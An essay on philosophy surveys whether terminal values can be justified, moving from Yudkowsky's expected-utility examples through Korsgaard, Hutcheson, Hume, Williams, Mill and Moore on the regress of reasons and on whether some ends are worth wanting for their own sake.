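# Whether terminal values can be justified, and whether actions can be checked against them

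## What terminal and instrumental values are

A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something an agent wants because of what the agent expects it to lead to. An agent is anyone or anything that acts on wants and beliefs, and in most of the philosophical literature it is a person. Philosophers often call a terminal value a "final end" or "ultimate end" and an instrumental value a "means". The distinction goes back at least to Aristotle, and people use it easily every day, though many struggle to state it.

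Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, begins with a man who wants chocolate. (Eliezer Yudkowsky writes on rationality and artificial intelligence.) The supermarket a mile down the road sells chocolate, so the man wants to go there. He can get there if he drives, he can drive if he gets into the car, and he can get into the car if he has his keys, so he puts the keys in his pocket. Then he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. He no longer wants to go there, and with that he loses his interest in the car and the keys as well. He takes the keys out of his pocket and orders a chocolate pizza. The keys, the car and the trip were instrumental values, and each of them mattered to him only because of the next link in the chain. The chocolate was the terminal value. (One could press him further and get him to say that he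 wants the pleasure of eating it, in which case the chocolate was a means too, and the pleasure was the end.)

A terminal value need not be important, as the chocolate example shows, and other values can outweigh it. Yudkowsky imagines wanting to save his sister's life and then learning that her survival would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. He would weep and let her die. He had still wanted her to live for its own sake, but the other things he wanted for their own sakes together outweighed it. A person can also value the same thing both terminally and instrumentally. For example, someone can run because she loves running and also because it keeps her healthy.

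### Wanting a thing and its being good

Many writers call terminal values "intrinsic" and contrast intrinsic value with instrumental value. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1996) argues that this contrast mixes two distinctions, one between final and instrumental goods and another between intrinsic and extrinsic goods. The first distinction is about how we value things. We value final goods for their own sake and instrumental goods for the sake of something else. The second is about where a thing's goodness comes from. Intrinsic goods have their goodness in themselves, while extrinsic goods get it from another source.

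Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. People who want a mink coat will not swap it for a plastic parka, even if the parka keeps out the cold better. Someone might list the coat with travel and peace of mind among the things he has always wanted, in which case he values it as an end. Yet nobody would care about coats if human beings did not feel the cold, and the appeal of mink also depends on economics and symbolism. Korsgaard thinks it absurd to say that the coat is good in itself. If she is right, the coat is both a final good and an extrinsic one. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests something similar about the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. We might reasonably value it for its own sake, he suggests, but only because of its history.

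The traditional view in moral philosophy had no room for such cases. As Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) describe it in *A Distinction in Value*, to value a thing for its own sake is to value it for the properties it has in itself. They side with Korsgaard and Kagan against this view. Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, replies that the famous examples fail by their own supporters' standards. He argues that if the pen is good as an end, that is because it was once useful, and it was useful because the thing it helped to bring about was good. The pen therefore owes its goodness to the goodness of something else, which a final good does not. Tucker rejects the defence that a value is derivative only when it depends *entirely* on the value of something else, because a knife's usefulness depends partly on its shape and would then count as final value, which nobody thinks it is.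 He concludes that the pen and the coat have sentimental value.

This quarrel is about what is good, whereas a terminal value, as defined above, is something that an agent *wants*. A collector can want Lincoln's pen for its own sake, whatever Tucker has shown about its goodness. Michael Pakaluk, discussing Korsgaard's essay in his blog post *Distinguished Distinctions* (2007), complains of this kind of mismatch in her definitions. He says that she explains final and instrumental goods by how we value things, but intrinsic and extrinsic goods by what has value, and he takes this as a sign that something has gone wrong. Whether or not he is right, anyone who discusses terminal values has to separate the fact that a person wants something for its own sake from the question of whether it is worth wanting. Some philosophers deny that this question has an answer.

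### A model of choice

English makes the distinction easy to lose, because people say "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin" with the same verb. Yudkowsky therefore sets out a small mathematical model in which nobody can confuse the two. The sister has pneumonia, and the model has four parts:

- a list of possible outcomes: she lives, or she dies;
- a list of possible actions: give her penicillin, or do not;
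- a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- a conditional probability function, which gives the probability of each outcome for each action. With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9 and dies with probability 0.1. Without it she lives with probability 0.3 and dies with probability 0.7.

The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the action, added up over all the outcomes. In symbols, with A for an action and O for an outcome:

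EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over every outcome O

For the two actions this gives:

EU(give penicillin) = (1 × 0.9) + (0 × 0.1) = 0.9

EU(do not give it) = (1 × 0.3) + (0 × 0.7) = 0.3

The agent takes the action with the higher figure and gives the penicillin.

The terminal value is in the utility function, which assigns 1 to the sister's life and no value to penicillin itself. The agent wants to give her penicillin only because it believes the drug would raise her chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.9. Suppose the agent now learns that she has a dangerous allergy, and lowers her chance of surviving the injection to 0.1. The expected utility of giving penicillin drops to 0.1, while the expected utility of withholding it is still 0.3, so the agent now wants to withhold it. In this model, a change in the relevant beliefs changes the agent's instrumental values but leaves its utility function,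 and so its terminal values, the same.

The simplest form of the model has no instrumental values. Each action leads directly to an outcome, and "she recovers and then a black hole swallows the Earth" counts as one outcome with its own very low utility. Instrumental values appear once the model includes the causal steps between action and outcome. If some state of affairs B usually leads to C, however one brings B about, then a planner who wants C can aim for B and save a lot of calculation. For Yudkowsky, an instrumental value is only this shortcut, and a sensible agent drops it where the regularity fails. A man who wants to get into his car so that he can drive to the shop will not tear the door off with a steam shovel, because getting in that way would not help him drive there.

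The model also shows the flaw in a familiar argument for universal selfishness, which confuses how people rank *actions* with which *outcomes* they want. A philosopher claims that people care only about their own states of mind, and that a mother helps her son because believing he is well makes her happy. Somebody objects that a mother may die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, which will not make her happy. The philosopher replies that she must still have valued that choice above the others. But that reply is about expected utility, and every agent in the model ranks its chosen action highest by expected utility, whatever it wants. The original claim was about utility, which measures how much she wanted each outcome, and someone who cared only about her own happiness would hardly assign high utility to an outcome in which her son is alive and she is dead.

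People can disagree about either function. If two people both want less crime but disagree about whether a gun ban would raise or lower it, they differ over the probabilities. If one of them also cares about freedom for its own sake, crime statistics can't settle the whole argument. Yudkowsky admits that it is hard for people to tell which kind of dispute they are having, or even what their own terminal values are. For example, reducing crime can feel like an end in itself until they notice that they want it for the sake of people's lives and happiness.

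The probabilities in the model can be wrong. An agent who badly misjudges how likely penicillin is to help patients like the sister has made a factual mistake. The utilities, however, are simply given, and the formula contains nothing to compare them with. The mathematics does not establish whether the same is true of real terminal values.

### Reasons, causes and the regress

Justifying a terminal value means giving a reason that counts in favour of holding it, which is different from explaining why someone holds it. Childhood habit and human biology may fully explain a man's love of chocolate without giving him, or anyone else, a reason to love it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009) gives the example of Galahad, who sticks pins in the flag of Paraguay because he hates Paraguayans, wants to destroy them, and believes the superstition that this is the most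 efficient way to do it. This explains why he does it, but gives no reason in favour of doing it.

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) discusses the idea, which readers took from the satirist Bernard Mandeville, that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. She allows that this might be a reasonable account of how moral practices arose, but objects that people who believed it would stop feeling bound by those practices, because nobody gives up what they most want for a politician's convenience. When morality requires something hard of people, they want to know what justifies the requirement. Korsgaard calls this "the normative question".

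When someone gives a reason for what he wants, one can ask for the reason behind that reason, and so on. This chain is a regress of reasons. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) gives a typical example. Asked why it is good to help people in need, someone might answer that it is good that they get what they need. Asked why that is good, he might say that it brings them pleasure. If he is then asked what is good about their pleasure, he will probably say, as most people do, that it just is good.

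There are only three ways such a chain can go. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *The Regress Problem*, trace them to the ancient sceptic Agrippa, who was concerned with reasons for beliefs, but they apply equally to reasons for wants:

- The chain goes on for ever, with a new reason behind every reason.
- The chain goes round in a circle. A man works to earn money, spends the money on food, and eats to stay strong enough to work.
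- The chain stops at something for which he gives no further reason.

The sceptics objected to all three. Nobody, however long they lived, could follow an endless chain to the point where the justification starts. In a circle, each claim ends up supporting itself. If the chain stops, one can ask why it stops there. Any answer extends the chain, and without an answer the stopping point looks arbitrary. Aristotle thought it was clear that chains do stop and that this is no defect. In his view, people who want a reason for everything are looking for one where there can be none, since the starting point of a proof is not itself proved. Other philosophers have defended a version of the circle in which a whole system of beliefs support one another, and a few have defended the endless chain.

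The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley held that all value is extrinsic, so he denied that a chain of values has to end in something good in its own right. Even if every chain does end, they need not all end in the same place, so a person may have many terminal values.

In *The Absurd*, Thomas Nagel (1971) thinks that chains of justification end all the time in ordinary life. It is reasonable to take aspirin for a headache, or to pull a child's hand away from a hot stove, without any larger purpose. He argues that if every reason needed a further reason behind it, nobody could ever give a reason for anything. But he later points out that we can also ask why we should bother to make ourselves comfortable. He treats this as a real question, even though we will take the aspirin without answering it, and he doubts that we could answer it without arguing in a circle.

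His two remarks are compatible, because *needing* a justification is different from *admitting* one. A value needs a justification if an agent is at fault for holding it without one. It admits a justification if something could count as a reason for holding it. A person with a headache doesn't need to justify wanting the pain to stop, but there might be a good argument for wanting it, for instance that pain is bad. Galahad's hatred seems to need a justification, and there may be none. David Hume argued from the regress that ultimate ends do not depend on reason at all. If he was right, they neither need nor admit a justification. A philosopher can also accept half of this and hold that people don't need to defend some of their ends, although a good defence exists.

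Does a terminal value need a justification, and could it have one? And when an agent acts for the sake of a terminal value, how can anyone tell whether the action serves it?

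## The view that terminal values neither need nor admit reasons

On the Humean view, people can use reason to assess beliefs and means, but not ultimate ends. They are not at fault for holding a terminal value without a reason, and they could not have a reason for holding one. Aristotle and Nagel could accept that terminal values don't need reasons, since both thought that chains of reasons may properly stop. It is much harder to establish that terminal values can't have reasons. Hume gave several arguments for this claim, including one he took from the older philosopher Francis Hutcheson.

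### Hutcheson: reasons that move and reasons that justify

Hutcheson wrote *Illustrations on the Moral Sense* (1728) against rationalists such as Samuel Clarke, who thought that people perceive right and wrong by reason, much as they perceive the truths of mathematics. He distinguished two meanings of "the reason for an action". An *exciting* reason is a truth that moves someone to act. For example, a man who loves luxury pursues wealth because wealth buys pleasures. A *justifying* reason is a truth that leads us to approve of an action. We approve of risking one's life in a just war because it tends to protect one's countrymen.

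Hutcheson thinks there cannot be an exciting reason for an ultimate end. An exciting reason shows that a thing leads to something else the person wants. If someone had such a reason for his ultimate end, he would want it for the sake of that other thing, so it would not be ultimate. If he had such a reason for every end, he would want each thing for the sake of the next in an infinite series, and he would have no ultimate end.

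Hutcheson considers several reasons someone might give for an ultimate end, and each either fails to motivate or relies on a desire the person already has. A man might say he wants happiness because nature has given him an instinct to pursue it. Hutcheson agrees that this is true, but says the instinct moves the man and the statement about it does not, just as rhubarb strengthens the stomach and the proposition "rhubarb strengthens the stomach" does not. Someone else might say he pursues the public good because God intends it. If he goes along with God because it will make him happy, he is relying on self-love, and if he does so because God has been good to him, he is relying on gratitude. A third man might point out that the happiness of a hundred people is a greater sum than the happiness of one. Hutcheson replies that this gives no motive to someone who cares nothing for other people,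 just as the fact that a hundred stones are more than one gives no motive to a man with no desire for heaps.

This is a good argument about what moves people, but it does not yet address justification. Tilley (2012), in *Exciting Reasons and Moral Rationalism in Hutcheson's Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, argues that the discussion of exciting reasons is not part of Hutcheson's case against the rationalists' account of right and wrong. In Tilley's view, Hutcheson is mainly answering Gilbert Burnet, a clergyman who had attacked his earlier work in letters to the *London Journal*.

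Hutcheson has another argument about justifying reasons. Showing that an action serves its end does not justify the action, because the worst actions can also serve their ends. So a justifying reason must concern the ultimate end itself. Hutcheson finds no truth that makes us approve of pursuing the public good, just as he finds none that makes us like a pleasant fruit. Someone who answers that it is *best* that all should be happy is either repeating the word "good" or saying that this is the happiest state, in which case they must still explain why they approve of other people's happiness. Hutcheson concludes that approval comes from a "moral sense", a natural capacity to approve of kindness when we meet it.

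He accepts the awkward consequence that a creature might have a moral sense that approved of malice. We would think that moral sense perverted, but we would be judging it by our own. An observer with no moral sense could see only that the creature was likely to have a worse life, since its pleasures would make it enemies. This is only an instrumental reason to prefer our moral sense.

### Hume's chain and its missing premise

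Hume illustrates the regress with a short conversation in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). If we ask a man why he exercises, he says that he wants to keep his health. His answer combines a want with a causal belief, that exercise preserves health, which could be false. If we ask why he wants health, he says that sickness is painful, which combines a want to avoid pain with the belief that sickness causes it. If we then ask why he hates pain, Hume says that he can never give a reason, because avoiding pain is an ultimate end, which he does not want for the sake of anything else.

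The man might instead have said that he needs his health to do his job, that the job brings him money, and that money brings him pleasure. Hume says it is absurd to ask for a reason beyond that. He argues that the chain of reasons cannot go on forever, so something must be desirable for its own sake, because it agrees with human feeling. He concludes that ultimate ends do not depend on the intellect in any way.

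The argument has three steps:

1. A person cannot want each thing for the sake of another for ever.
2. So there is something he wants, and not for the sake of anything else.
3. So nothing counts in favour of wanting it for its own sake.

If we grant Hume that chains neither go on forever nor go round in circles, the second step follows from the first, but the third does not follow from the second. In such a chain, a person wants each thing for the sake of the next, so when the chain ends, he has no *further goal*. He might still have a reason that doesn't involve one. "Because it hurts" is a natural reason to give for hating pain, and it picks out a feature of pain that may well count against it, even if it sounds like a non-answer because hurting is what pain does. The man's silence doesn't prove much either, since many people would be stuck if asked why two and two make four.

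The same distinction applies to beliefs. I may believe that my neighbour is at home because her car is outside, and believe that her car is outside because I can see it. I did not infer the second belief from any other, but it doesn't follow that nothing supports it.

To get from the second step to the third, Hume needs the further premise that every reason for wanting something is a fact about how it leads to something else the person already wants. With that premise, he barely needs the regress. Wanting a thing for its own sake means wanting it apart from what it leads to, so if all reasons concern what things lead to, no reason could support wanting it in that way. The argument therefore depends entirely on the premise, which the conversation about exercise does not support.

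### Passions cannot be true or false

Hume gives a separate argument that might supply what is missing in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*. He starts from the premise that reason discovers truth and falsehood. Something can be true or false only if it represents the world, as a belief does, and so can match the world or fail to match it. A passion, which for Hume includes any desire, represents nothing. His anger, he says, no more refers to anything beyond itself than does his being thirsty, or sick, or more than five foot high. So a passion cannot be contrary to truth or reason.

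Hume allows that a passion can loosely be called unreasonable in two cases. A person may fear or hope for something that does not exist, or may misjudge causes and effects and so choose means that will not achieve his end. In both cases the fault lies in the belief, and the passion gives way once he corrects it. Hume may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but his longing stops if you convince him that it isn't. Yudkowsky's agent behaves in much the same way when it learns of the penicillin allergy. Where there is no false belief, reason "can neither justify nor condemn" the passion.

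In the most notorious sentences of the *Treatise*, Hume says it is not contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. Nor is it contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness, or to prefer what he admits is his lesser good to his greater. Readers tend to forget the example of the stranger, but Hume is not recommending selfishness. He holds that these preferences are neither reasonable nor contrary to reason.

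Hume's claim that passions represent nothing looks wrong. Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, objects that we hope *for* something, fear something and despair *over* something. A knotted stomach and a racing heart could accompany grief, fear or some intense pleasure, and we can't tell which without knowing what the feeling is about. But she thinks this objection barely weakens Hume's position. It allows a desire to be contrary to reason if its object contradicts itself, such as the desire to be fashionably thin while eating Black Forest torte on demand. This rules out only impossible ends, so it still permits preferring the world's destruction to a scratched finger. Piper concludes that Hume is right about his examples, at least by his own standard, but for the wrong reason.

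A Humean can also repair the argument by saying that a desire can be about something without representing it as real. A desire for rain isn't mistaken when it is dry, as the belief that it is raining would be. This reply seems correct, and it preserves the point that desires are not true or false.

Even if terminal values are neither true nor false, it doesn't follow that there are no reasons for or against them. Actions are not true or false either, and most people think there are reasons for and against actions. Taken strictly, Hume's argument would rule those out as well. If a man wanted to recover and knew that a medicine would cure him, but left it on the shelf, he would have made no false judgement, so the argument would give no grounds for criticising even his failure to take the means to his end. (Kantians press the question whether the rule that we should take the means to our ends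 itself needs justification.) To reach his conclusion, Hume therefore has to assume both that reason's only function is to discover what is true and that there are no truths about what is worth wanting.

The same section of the *Treatise* contains an argument about motivation that might seem to support this view. Hume says that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts only because he wants to know what will pay his debts. Reason could oppose a passion only by producing a contrary impulse, which Hume says it cannot do alone. He concludes that reason is and ought only to be "the slave of the passions".

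Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, replies that anyone who is sure that reason cannot move us must already have decided that it requires nothing of us. If reason did require something of us, the Humean arguments could not show that a rational person would be unmoved by that requirement. If she is right, Hume cannot get his missing premise from claims about motivation either.

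The best support for this view comes from elsewhere in the *Enquiry* appendix, where Hume challenges the reader to find the fact that makes ingratitude wrong. We find only ill will or indifference in the ungrateful man, and these are not always crimes. Hume argues that the wrongness is not in the contrast between good done and ill returned, because the same contrast exists when someone repays ill treatment with kindness, and we praise that. A young tree that outgrows and kills its parent stands in the same relations to it as Nero did to his mother when he murdered her, but nobody blames the tree. Hume compares wrongness to beauty. Euclid described every quality of the circle without mentioning its beauty, because the beauty is an effect on the person looking.

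Hume also compares Oedipus, who did not know that the man he killed was his father, with Nero, who knew everything relevant about Agrippina when he killed her. Hume argues that once all the facts are known, the understanding has nothing left to discover, so the condemnation of Nero must come from feeling.

A critic can object that the tree is not aware of what it is doing, so its relation to its parent is hardly the same as Nero's. The critic can also deny that all the facts are in before we have asked whether the end was worth pursuing, but must then explain what this extra fact is and how anyone detects it. Hume has not shown that no such explanation is possible, but he has made it fair to ask for one, and this request supports the Humean view more than the regress does.

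### Counting grass and howling at the moon

Piper argues that if the Humean view is true, we have to accept some strange verdicts. On the model of rationality that many economists and decision theorists use, people act rationally when they efficiently pursue whatever ends they have, and reason does not assess the ends themselves. Her examples are John Rawls's man who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass, someone who spends his evenings howling at the moon, and the millionaire Howard Hughes, who in his last years lay drugged in a dark, sealed room, watching old films and shunning all human contact while he accumulated vast quantities of land and money. Piper finds each of these ends patently irrational. The model can't explain why, and it classifies anyone who pursues them efficiently as rational by default.

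Piper thinks the model also doesn't work as a way to justify morality. Writers from Hobbes to Rawls have argued that a rational chooser would adopt their moral theory whatever her ends were. But a theory that serves any ends whatever also serves wicked ones, and it is hard to see how that could justify it morally. If the philosopher stipulates that the chooser is benevolent, the justification no longer applies to everyone.

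A strict Humean will answer the odd cases by saying that he never called the grass-counter rational, but only denied that reason can assess his end. He can add that real cases disturb us because we suspect that the person has other wants, such as company or health, which his way of life frustrates. This explains many cases, but not that of a grass-counter who is well informed and content. Here the Humean has to say that we find the man's life sad or baffling and mistake that reaction for a judgement of reason. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, a paper on the modern form of this dispute, makes the fair point that an argument that relies on intuitions about cases fails to convince anyone who does not share them.

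Some of Hume's readers have tried to avoid the verdicts by finding a richer account of ends in his own work. They rely mainly on what he calls the calm passions, desires such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, which often operate so quietly that people mistake them for reason. Hume also describes a "steady and general" point of view from which we correct our feelings for distance, much as we allow for distance in judging an object's size. A statesman who served another country long ago moves us less than one who serves our own today, but we can admit that their merit is equal. Similarly, a small pleasure close at hand may look better than our health or reputation, and we regret choosing it. Perhaps, then, the rational ends are the ones we would still favour from the steady point of view.

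Piper reconstructs this reading at length and then rejects it. Hume says that the calm passions are passions, and that people call them reason by an abuse of language. She reads the steady view as enlightened self-interest. We reach it by putting ourselves in other people's places until we see which interests we share. The resulting conventions are means to what each of us already wants. She also considers the suggestion that the passions are rational because they follow regular, universal laws. She replies that litmus paper changes colour in acid according to a law, but this doesn't make the colour or the acid rational. She concludes that we must take Hume at his word.

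This is a persuasive reading of Hume, but a Humean doesn't have to show that the steady view belongs to reason. He can say that a person who gives up his health for a small pleasure is going against other things he cares about, and that those things count against the choice. That would let the Humean criticise an end without appealing to any standard outside the person.

### Williams's internal reasons

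The philosopher Bernard Williams developed a similar view in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). He distinguishes two readings of the statement "he has a reason to do it". On the *internal* reading, it is false unless the action would serve some motive the person has. On the *external* reading, it can be true whatever his motives are. Williams argues that only internal reasons exist.

Williams's account is looser than the simple model on which a person has a reason to do whatever satisfies one of his desires. A desire that rests on a false belief gives no reason, so a man who wants to drink something only because he wrongly believes it is gin has no reason to drink it. A person's "motivational set" includes loyalties, patterns of emotion, projects and dispositions to value things, and none of these need be selfish. Deliberation also does more than identify what would bring about a desired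 result. Someone may find that he can achieve two ends by pursuing one before the other, or decide which of two conflicting ends matters more to him. He may also vividly imagine success and find that he no longer wants it. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, gives the formula Williams came to prefer, that a person has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads to it from his motivational set.

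Williams argues for this view through Owen Wingrave, the hero of a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, since all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. The family's claim can still be true if it is external, but Williams asks what it could then mean.

A reason has to be something a person could act on, so it must be able to explain an action. The truth of an external claim can't by itself explain anything Owen does, because the claim is supposed to be true even while he is unmoved. His believing it might explain his enlisting, but a man who believes that family honour is a reason to fight already has a motive, and so has an internal reason. The family must therefore mean that Owen would acquire the motive if he considered the matter correctly, and not merely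 because a stirring speech worked on his feelings. The external claim is then that rational deliberation would lead Owen to want to enlist, whatever he wanted to begin with. Williams cannot see how it could, because deliberation has to start from something Owen already cares about, and any reason he reaches that way is internal.

The argument depends on its last step, and an opponent will attack it there. She can say that a person who thinks correctly about cruelty sees that it is worth avoiding, and that this insight need not come from an earlier desire. Williams denies that thinking can work this way, but that is very close to the point in dispute. Korsgaard criticizes him along with Hume because he can rule out such insights only if he already knows what reason requires. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, thinks that most readers have misunderstood the argument. On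 his reading, Williams begins with an analysis of what a reason *is*: to believe that something is a reason for you to act is to believe that it explains why you would act if you deliberated soundly. This makes the argument more coherent, but an opponent can still reject the analysis.

Another possible problem, raised in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, is that the view fails on its own terms because it relies on a rationally sound route. If the agent's own motives determine which routes are sound, a man who doesn't care about consistency can't be faulted for deliberating badly. If something else determines it, at least one standard applies to him regardless of what he wants.

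Williams concedes to his critics that rationality covers more than matching means to ends. He also admits that his account is vague, since no fixed line separates rational thought from inspiration or conversion, but he regards this vagueness as a merit. He says that a man who needs medicine has no reason to take it if he does not care about his health and could not come to care about it by deliberating. But he adds that we seldom know this about anyone, and that when we urge the man to take the medicine, we usually suspect that at some level he wants to be well.

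Critics can still call a person cruel, selfish or imprudent, or say that things would be better if he were different. But they may not add that he is irrational if nothing in his motives supports the charge. Williams calls that charge "bluff", and says that the trouble with an egoist is not usually irrationality.

Blame is harder for Williams to accommodate. In a passage that the legal philosopher John Gardner quotes, Williams writes that we can blame a man for neglecting his wife even if he has no motive to care about her, and that this seems to presuppose a reason that does not depend on his motives. Queloz describes one answer, which Williams suggested and Miranda Fricker developed. When we tell the man that he has a reason to treat her better, the statement may be false at the time, but if he wants our respect, hearing it may give him the motive that makes it true. This explains why blame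 is useful with a man who cares what we think, but it explains less about why we blame a man who doesn't.

Critics also object that people rarely consult their own desires when they think about what matters. Someone who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration does not add "and I happen to care about this" as a premise. Queloz replies that the Humean account never required people to do so. A person's motives can explain why something strikes him as a reason without being part of his reasoning, just as our eyes let us see without appearing in what we see. His chain of reasons can end in a claim about human beings that doesn't mention him. Terminal values feel like responses to something that deserves them, but this feeling is not evidence for or against the Humean view, since a person could have it whether or not his values really answered to something outside him.

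Williams drops part of Hume's claim. He allows reasons for or against a terminal value, as long as they come from other things the person cares about. A man may reject an end, such as an ambition, because he sees what pursuing it would do to his children. But Williams's account supplies no reason for the whole set of things the man cares about. If Owen and his family all deliberated without a mistake, they might still have no common reason to settle whether he should enlist. An agent with no false beliefs and no inconsistency among its values would have nothing left to correct.

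## The view that some things are worth wanting for their own sake

Value realists think that an agent with no false beliefs and consistent values could still want the wrong things. They hold that some things are worth wanting whether or not anyone wants them, and that an agent indifferent to those things is making a mistake. This lets them end the regress of justifications at an answer like "because it hurts", since they think the way pain feels is itself a reason to avoid it, whatever else the pain leads to.

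It is hard to say how anyone could know that some things are worth wanting for their own sake, and philosophers have given quite different answers. Most discussions start with John Stuart Mill, who may not have been a realist in the full sense but thought there are rational grounds for accepting an ultimate end.

### Mill's proof

Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), agrees with Hume about the chain. We prove that something is good by showing that it is a means to something we already admit to be good. Medicine is good because it leads to health, and music is good partly because it gives pleasure, but nobody can prove in this way that health or pleasure is good. Mill denies that we must therefore accept or reject an ultimate end by "blind impulse, or arbitrary choice". He says that proof also has a wider meaning, in which it is enough to offer considerations that can lead the intellect to agree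 or disagree, and that philosophers have nothing better for their other disputed questions.

The end he defends is happiness, by which he means pleasure and freedom from pain. Mill gives his considerations in chapter 4:

1. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. In the same way, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
2. Each person desires his own happiness, so each person's happiness is a good to that person.
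3. The general happiness is therefore a good to all persons taken together.
4. People desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and the parts of happiness, so nothing else is desirable as an end.

The fourth step looks false, since people want virtue for its own sake, and misers want money for its own sake. Mill accepts both examples. Money was originally worth only what it would buy, but through long association with those things it can become part of what a person means by happiness, and he then wants it for itself. Mill thinks virtue becomes an end in the same way, and that we should encourage this. He then makes a much bolder claim, that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are the same psychological fact, and he asks readers to confirm this by observing themselves. Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's “Proof” of the Principle of Utility*, defends the structure of the proof but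 finds it hard to see why Mill thought the evidence would support this claim.

The most famous objection is to the first step. Moore (1903), in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, argues that Mill commits an obvious fallacy. "Visible" means that people *can* see a thing, so seeing it proves that it is visible. But "desirable" means that people *ought* to desire a thing, just as "detestable" means that they ought to detest it. Since people can desire bad things, the fact that they desire something doesn't show that they ought to. Moore adds that Mill himself writes of better and nobler objects of desire, which would make little sense if desiring a thing were enough to make it good.

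Moore calls this the "naturalistic fallacy", by which he means identifying goodness with a natural property such as being pleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005) sets out his main argument against it, the open-question argument. If "good" meant "pleasant", "pleasure is good" would mean only that pleasure is pleasant. But people can sensibly dispute whether pleasure is good. Critics reply that goodness might still turn out to be a natural property, just as water is H₂O even though nobody could have learned this by thinking about the word "water". Philosophers still disagree about that reply, but it doesn't help Mill if he meant to *deduce* that happiness is desirable from the fact that people desire it.

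### Desire as evidence

Sayre-McCord thinks that Mill was offering evidence. When a tomato looks red to me, I have evidence that it is red. I could be mistaken, and "red" does not mean "looks red to someone", but the evidence is still good. On this reading, to desire something is for it to seem good to you, and seeming good is evidence of being good. Orsi, in *Mill’s Proof and the Guise of the Good*, puts the argument like this:

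- If we desire a thing, it appears desirable to us.
- The way things appear is normally evidence of the way they are, although other evidence can defeat it.
- So if we desire a thing, we have evidence that it is desirable, although other evidence can defeat it.

This avoids Moore's charge, since there can be bad desires just as there can be optical illusions. It also avoids deriving a claim about value from a fact about psychology, because Sayre-McCord takes the evidence to be the content of the experience, roughly "this is good", rather than the fact that somebody had it. If he is right, people can be justified in holding a terminal value in much the way they are justified in believing what they see.

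Orsi admits that the reading has weak points. Mill compared "desirable" with "visible", not with "red", so the reading doesn't fit his words exactly. Mill also called desire the *sole* evidence, and the argument doesn't show that. If nobody minded people destroying trees for fun, there might still be other evidence that it was bad. And some urges don't make their objects look good. Mill describes people on the edge of a precipice who feel a strong impulse to throw themselves off, though the thought horrifies them. Orsi answers that such an impulse is not really a desire. That may be true, but a sceptic will suspect that he has narrowed the word to save the theory.

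The comparison with colour has a deeper problem. I can check whether the tomato is red by taking it to the window or measuring the light coming off it. If I doubt that something I want is good, I can consult my other desires and other people's, but it is not clear what else I can do. On this account, Galahad's desire to destroy all Paraguayans must be some evidence that their destruction would be good. Mill's defender will say that everyone else's desires, above all the Paraguayans', outweigh it. A Humean can agree and still think that we have learned only what people want.

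The third step of the proof has its own problem, because "each person's happiness is good to that person" does not obviously imply anything about everyone's combined happiness. F. H. Bradley, a Victorian critic, joked that Mill had argued either that everybody desires his own pleasure because he desires his own pleasure, or that everybody desires his own pleasure and therefore everybody else's. Sayre-McCord answers that a man who wants to be happy may see happiness itself as good, and not merely the fact that it is his, just as someone may want to get a cake because he sees the cake as good. He would then have to admit that something good has happened when a stranger is happy, even if he gains nothing by it. Sayre-McCord allows that one can doubt whether everyone sees his own happiness this way.

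### Moore on self-evidence

Mill opposed the intuitionists, who held that we know the first principles of morals without evidence from experience. But Macleod suggests in *Mill, Intuitions and Normativity* that Mill had more in common with them than people usually think. Moore agreed with Mill that ultimate ends have no ordinary proof. He argues in the chapter *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* that every claim about what is good rests in the end on a "self-evident" claim, which we must simply accept or reject because we cannot deduce it from any other.

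When Moore calls a claim self-evident, he means that it does not follow from any other claim. He does not mean that it is true because it seems true to him, or even to all mankind, since nothing is true merely because it appears so. He can give no reason why the claim is true, but he can say that he believes it because its truth is evident to him, and he thinks that is reason enough to assert it. He does not think intuition is infallible. So the fact that something is good can be a reason to want it, and a person can be justified in believing that it is good even though no further fact proves it.

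Moore uses what he calls the method of isolation to find out what is good in itself. In "The Ideal", the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he asks the reader to imagine a thing existing absolutely alone and consider whether its existence would be good. The method is meant to expose things that seem good in themselves only because we cannot do without them. For example, money matters a great deal in our world, but a universe containing only money would be worthless.

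Moore's best-known use of the method is against Henry Sidgwick, who had written that no one would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. Moore thinks it is rational. He asks the reader to imagine two worlds, one as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and the other a heap of filth. No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody will enjoy the one or suffer from the other. Moore still thinks it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if no greater good were within reach. If he is right, beauty is worth wanting for its own sake, and Sidgwick was wrong to confine ultimate ends to human life.

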